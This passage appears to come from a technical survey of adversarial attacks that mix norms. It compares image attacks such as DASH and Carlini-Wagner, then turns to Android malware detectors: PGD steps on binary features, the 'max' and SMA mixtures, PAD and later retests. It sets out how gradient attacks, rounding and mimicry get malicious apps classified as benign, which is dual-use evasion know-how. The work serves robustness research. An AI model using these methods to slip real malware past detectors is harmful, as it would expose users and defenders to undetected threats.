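No one seems to have independently replicated MPA. Later work has combined norms in other ways, some also pixel by pixel. Shirian and colleagues describe SAIF, an attack by Imtiaz and colleagues that jointly optimises a perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit and a soft mask with an ℓ1 limit. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) reduces both the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation and the number of values it changes. Its attack, like the capped ℓ1 attack, uses a second norm to make the perturbation smaller.

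*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines whole attacks instead of pixels. It runs ten existing attacks on an image, averages the results using softmax weights learned for each attack, and passes that average to the next stage. The training loss rewards low confidence in the correct class and high structural similarity (SSIM), so there is no overall norm limit.

Adding stages also raises the question of whether the gain comes from better search or a larger perturbation budget. On a robust CIFAR-100 network, one stage had an average success rate of 51.9%, with an SSIM of 98.5 on a scale where identical images score 100. Two stages reached 99.5%, but SSIM fell to 94.6 and LPIPS, which measures perceptual distance, rose from 0.0027 to 0.0115. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the second stage helps the attack escape poor local optima. But the second stage also starts from an image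 that the first has already changed, and they describe no projection back to a ball around the original.

Their comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack, an ℓ2 method, comes closer to comparing attacks at equal visibility. On the same network, both attacks fooled the model on every image when no filter cleaned the input first, and both had an SSIM of 94.4. On a CIFAR-10 network, both succeeded on 99.8% of images, but the Carlini-Wagner images had the higher SSIM, 95.4 compared with 93.2.

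DASH had a large advantage only when a defence such as JPEG compression processed the image before classification. With JPEG compression on the CIFAR-100 network, DASH succeeded on 99.9% of images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 87.7%. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to their loss, which keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the model first misclassifies the image, whereas the Carlini-Wagner loss stops then. If they are right, much of the advantage comes from the choice of loss rather than the mixing of norms.

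## Mixing steps on binary features: malware detection

In malware detection, an attack can use a norm to choose each step without using it to limit the total perturbation. A typical detector for Android apps reads a list of binary features, each 1 if the app has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't, and classifies the app as malicious or benign. The attacker wants a malicious app to pass as benign, but the app must still work, so the attacker can change only some features, sometimes in only one direction.

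Each feature has its own permitted range. If the attacker can add a feature but not remove it, its value may move from 0 to 1, but must stay at 1 if it starts there. The allowed set is all the binary vectors inside the resulting box, and no norm ball limits their distance from the original.

### Steps and rounding

*A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li et al., 2020) adapts PGD to binary features by letting them take fractional values during the search. As with images, the ℓ1 step changes only one feature (here usually by a full 1), the ℓ2 step changes all permitted features in proportion to their gradients, and the ℓ∞ step changes them all by the same amount.

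After each step, the attack clips every feature to its range. At the end it rounds each one to the nearest permitted value.

In the following example, the attacker can add the first three features and remove the fourth. The fifth can't change, so the attacker leaves it out of the step. The step lengths are 1 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.02 for ℓ∞.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
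|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −6 |
| After the ℓ1 step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounded | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the ℓ2 step | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the ℓ∞ step | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rounding preserves the ℓ1 step but undoes the other two. An ℓ2 step of length 0.5 from a binary vector changes each value by at most 0.5, so rounding undoes it, apart from ties at exactly 0.5.

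Fractional changes do build up if the attack rounds only at the end. If the gradient stayed the same, ℓ2 steps would flip the first two features after two steps, the third after three and the fourth after six, while ℓ∞ steps would flip all four together after 26.

The number of changed features can therefore differ greatly between attacks. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, used vectors of 10,000 features. Against an undefended network, their ℓ∞ attack changed 2,773 features on average, while an attack that changes one feature at a time changed 4.5.

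### One allowed set for every step

If the loss is linear, the best perturbation flips every permitted feature whose flip raises the loss. All three kinds of step eventually reach this perturbation, provided the ℓ1 attack skips features it has already flipped. In the example, the total gain is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 whichever norm the attacker uses.

This is why the objection that MPA gets a larger budget, by giving each group of pixels the full radius of its own norm, doesn't apply here. Every candidate has to end in the same box, whichever step produced it, so mixing steps doesn't enlarge the set of allowed perturbations. If a mixed attack breaks more examples than a single-norm attack, it must have searched better or used more computation. This doesn't hold for comparisons with attacks that can only add features, because their allowed set is smaller.

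The objection would still not apply if the number of changes were limited, because all the steps would share one allowed set. If an attacker flips k binary features, the perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of k, an ℓ2 norm of √k and an ℓ∞ norm of 1, so an ℓ1 limit of 25 is the same as an ℓ2 limit of 5. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition in which the attacker may change at most 25, 50 or 100 features.

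### The "max" and iterative "max" mixtures

Li and Li applied Tramèr and Boneh's max strategy to malware detection. Their "max" attack runs PGD to completion separately with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps, and again with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each feature separately, then keeps the result with the highest loss. The iterative version repeats this for up to five rounds, starting each round from the result kept in the previous one, and stops early if the loss no longer changes.

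They tested it on two collections of Android apps, using 5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign apps from Drebin, and 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps from Androzoo. The attacks perturbed 800 malicious test apps from each collection. The table gives robust accuracy, which here is the share of those 800 apps that the detector still classified as malicious. The ensemble combines several networks and trains on "max" perturbations.

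| Apps | Detector | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Adam | "Max" | Iterative "max" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Trained on ℓ∞ steps | 41.5% | 96.0% | 48.8% | 93.5% | 30.1% | 22.8% |
| Drebin | Trained on "max" | 90.1% | 96.0% | 72.4% | 96.6% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Drebin | Ensemble | 85.3% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 94.8% | 71.0% | 38.3% |
| Androzoo | Undefended | 22.6% | 51.1% | 22.6% | 50.3% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
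| Androzoo | Trained on ℓ∞ steps | 37.9% | 74.0% | 97.8% | 85.1% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Androzoo | Trained on "max" | 89.9% | 76.5% | 52.4% | 93.5% | 42.3% | 29.8% |
| Androzoo | Ensemble | 88.4% | 95.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% | 83.9% | 59.6% |

On Androzoo, the network trained on ℓ∞ steps has a measured robustness of 97.8% under ℓ∞ attacks but only 37.9% under ℓ1 attacks. Both attacks search the same box, so the 97.8% overstates the network's robustness. For images, such a gap could instead mean that the network is robust inside one ball and not inside another.

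With only two classes, the perturbation with the highest loss is also the most likely to fool the detector, so the "max" attack should never do worse than its best component if the runs are the same. On the undefended Androzoo network, it does exactly as well as ℓ1. Its largest lead in the table is on the first network, where it lowers accuracy 11 points more than ℓ1 does because different components succeed on different apps.

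The iterative version adds much more in some cases, such as 33 points on the Drebin ensemble. But it can run five times as long, and Li and Li did not compare it with a single-norm attack given the same extra time. Their ℓ1 attack changed one feature per step for at most 100 steps, so extra rounds could help that attack simply by letting it make more changes.

Mimicry, a gradient-free attack, beat both mixtures on every Androzoo detector. It moves a malicious app's feature vector toward that of a benign app, repeats this with several benign apps and keeps the best result. With 30 benign apps, it cut the "max"-trained Androzoo network's accuracy to 22.9%, compared with 29.8% for iterative "max". Gradient steps that start from the same malicious app may all miss a combination of features that is common in benign apps.

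On Drebin, training on the mixture also raised the share of benign apps wrongly classified as malicious, from 0.32% to 3.66%.

### The Stepwise Mixture of Attacks

In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) moved the comparison inside the loop. Their Stepwise Mixture of Attacks (SMA) has the same form as MSD but uses one box instead of three balls. PAD, the defence that trains on SMA, adds a second network to the malware detector. This network gives a high score ψ to feature vectors that look unlike ordinary apps. If the score exceeds a threshold and the first network classifies the app as benign, the system withholds that classification and refers the app for further analysis.

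The attacker must fool both networks, so SMA tries to raise F − λψ, where F is the malware detector's loss and λ sets how much the second network counts. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of F − λψ at the current point.
2. Take a step under each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and clip each result to the box.
3. Round a copy of each candidate to a binary vector and compute F − λψ for it.
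4. Continue from the unrounded candidate whose rounded copy scored highest.

During training, SMA perturbs the malicious apps in each batch, and both networks then learn from the original and perturbed feature vectors. Li and colleagues score rounded copies because doing so improved robustness in early experiments.

Sharing a box removes one weakness of MSD, since switching norms no longer undoes earlier progress. But rounding can tilt the choice heavily toward ℓ1. In the five-feature example, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ candidates round back to the starting vector, so their scores don't change, and SMA picks ℓ1 whenever flipping its one feature helps. The example uses PAD's own ℓ2 and ℓ∞ step lengths. If all three candidates start from the last one selected, as in MSD, the next iteration again starts from a binary vector and the same thing happens. (The printed update rule could also mean that each norm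 continues its own perturbation, in which case the fractional changes would build up.)

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

PAD uses a convex function for ψ. If F is smooth and λ is large enough, the curvature of ψ outweighs that of F, and F − λψ becomes concave, with a single peak. For this case, Li and colleagues prove that after T iterations, the share of the possible gain that the attack has still missed is at most

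exp(−rT/d)

where d is the number of features and r depends on the curvature and is never above 1. With d = 10,000 and T = 100, the bound is no lower than exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees only about 1% of the possible gain, although the attack may do far better in practice.

The condition does not fully hold either. Curvature measurements on Malscan, another collection of Android apps, showed that F − λψ still curved upward in some directions. A perfectly concave loss would also weaken the case for mixing, because a single-norm attack could not get stuck on a lower peak, at least before rounding.

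### Where SMA lost to its own ℓ1 step

Li and colleagues compared eight detectors on Drebin and Malscan. One was undefended, two had adversarial training, four added a second network without hardening it against attacks on both networks, and the last was PAD trained on SMA. The attacker knew both networks. The table shows robust accuracy for the three detectors that resisted the attacks best.

| Apps | Attack | Trained on ℓ∞ steps | Trained on "max" | PAD with SMA |
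|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | ℓ1 | 44.5% | 80.9% | 89.7% |
| Drebin | ℓ2 | 89.7% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Drebin | ℓ∞ | 96.6% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Drebin | "Max" | 44.4% | 80.6% | 89.1% |
| Drebin | Iterative "max" | 43.4% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| Drebin | SMA | 57.8% | 84.1% | 94.5% |
| Drebin | Mimicry, 30 benign apps | 66.5% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Malscan | ℓ1 | 6.0% | 71.7% | 84.9% |
| Malscan | ℓ2 | 63.9% | 81.6% | 95.9% |
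| Malscan | ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Malscan | "Max" | 5.7% | 61.8% | 85.3% |
| Malscan | Iterative "max" | 1.6% | 47.1% | 83.5% |
| Malscan | SMA | 28.8% | 78.4% | 97.5% |
| Malscan | Mimicry, 30 benign apps | 39.9% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

SMA is weaker than the plain ℓ1 attack in all six comparisons, by 3 to 23 points. SMA ran for 100 iterations and the ℓ1 attack for 500, and choosing among norms didn't make up for the difference. Because the iteration counts differ, the result doesn't prove that choosing among norms weakens the attack. PAD's high accuracy under SMA is weak evidence of robustness, because PAD was trained on the same attack.

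The ℓ2 step length printed in the paper is probably wrong. The paper gives 200 steps of length 0.002, which add up to at most 0.4, so no feature could rise from 0 to 0.5 and rounding would erase the whole attack. Yet the ℓ2 attack reduced the undefended Drebin network's accuracy to 3.5%.

SMA looked far stronger than "max" when the attacker didn't know about the second network. On Malscan, SMA reduced the accuracy of one detector with an unhardened second network to 7.3%, while "max" left it at 98.2%. Li and colleagues explain that SMA stops as soon as it evades the malware detector, so its changes are too small for the second network to detect. The "max" attack makes larger changes, which that network does detect. When the attacker took both networks into account, each attack reduced this detector's accuracy to about 0.9%, so SMA's earlier advantage came mainly from stopping early.

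PAD was the most robust detector under most attacks, but it's unclear how much SMA contributed. PAD differs from the "max"-trained detector in its attack, its second network and its training settings, and none of the eight detectors combines PAD with "max" or ℓ1 training. PAD also misclassified more benign apps as malicious than the undefended network did (8.6% compared with 2.7% on Malscan).

### Retests with better rounding

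Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, retested these defences on Malscan with up to 10,000 iterations per attack and settings tuned to each detector. They also replaced plain rounding with a method that sorts the features by how far the attack has moved them, then flips them fully, one at a time, until the detector classifies the sample as benign. In the five-feature example, this method would flip the first feature, which the ℓ2 step changed by 0.37, whereas plain rounding would erase that change.

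The rounding method matters most for attacks that make many small changes. With the new rounding, the Carlini-Wagner attack, an ℓ2 method, succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended network, compared with 49.5% with the better of two older rounding methods. Against PAD, the rates were 36.8% and 8.3%.

With enough iterations and careful rounding, PGD with ℓ2 steps alone succeeded on 79.9% of malicious apps against PAD. In the 2023 tests, the ℓ2 attack succeeded on about 4%, and iterative "max", the strongest of the mixtures, on about 17%. The two studies split the data separately, so their copies of PAD may differ, but the large gap suggests that the earlier attacks searched poorly.

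Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also built σ-binary, an attack that tries to change as few features as possible. It succeeded against PAD on 36.3% of apps with fewer than ten changes, on 89.8% with up to 50, and on 94.6% without a limit. Against the "max"-trained detector, it succeeded on 96.6% without a limit, so PAD's advantage nearly disappears when the attacker can change any number of features. They did not rerun "max" or SMA as attacks, so their results don't show whether a mixture with the same tuning and rounding would find even more errors.

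Varied training examples may help even if mixing norms is not the best way to produce them. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains an attacker to learn a general policy for changing Drebin features, and collects the successful examples found during training. Detectors trained on these examples resisted an unfamiliar attacker better than detectors trained on examples optimised separately for each app. The paper credits the diversity of the examples, but it compares learned policies with per-app searches, not one norm with several.
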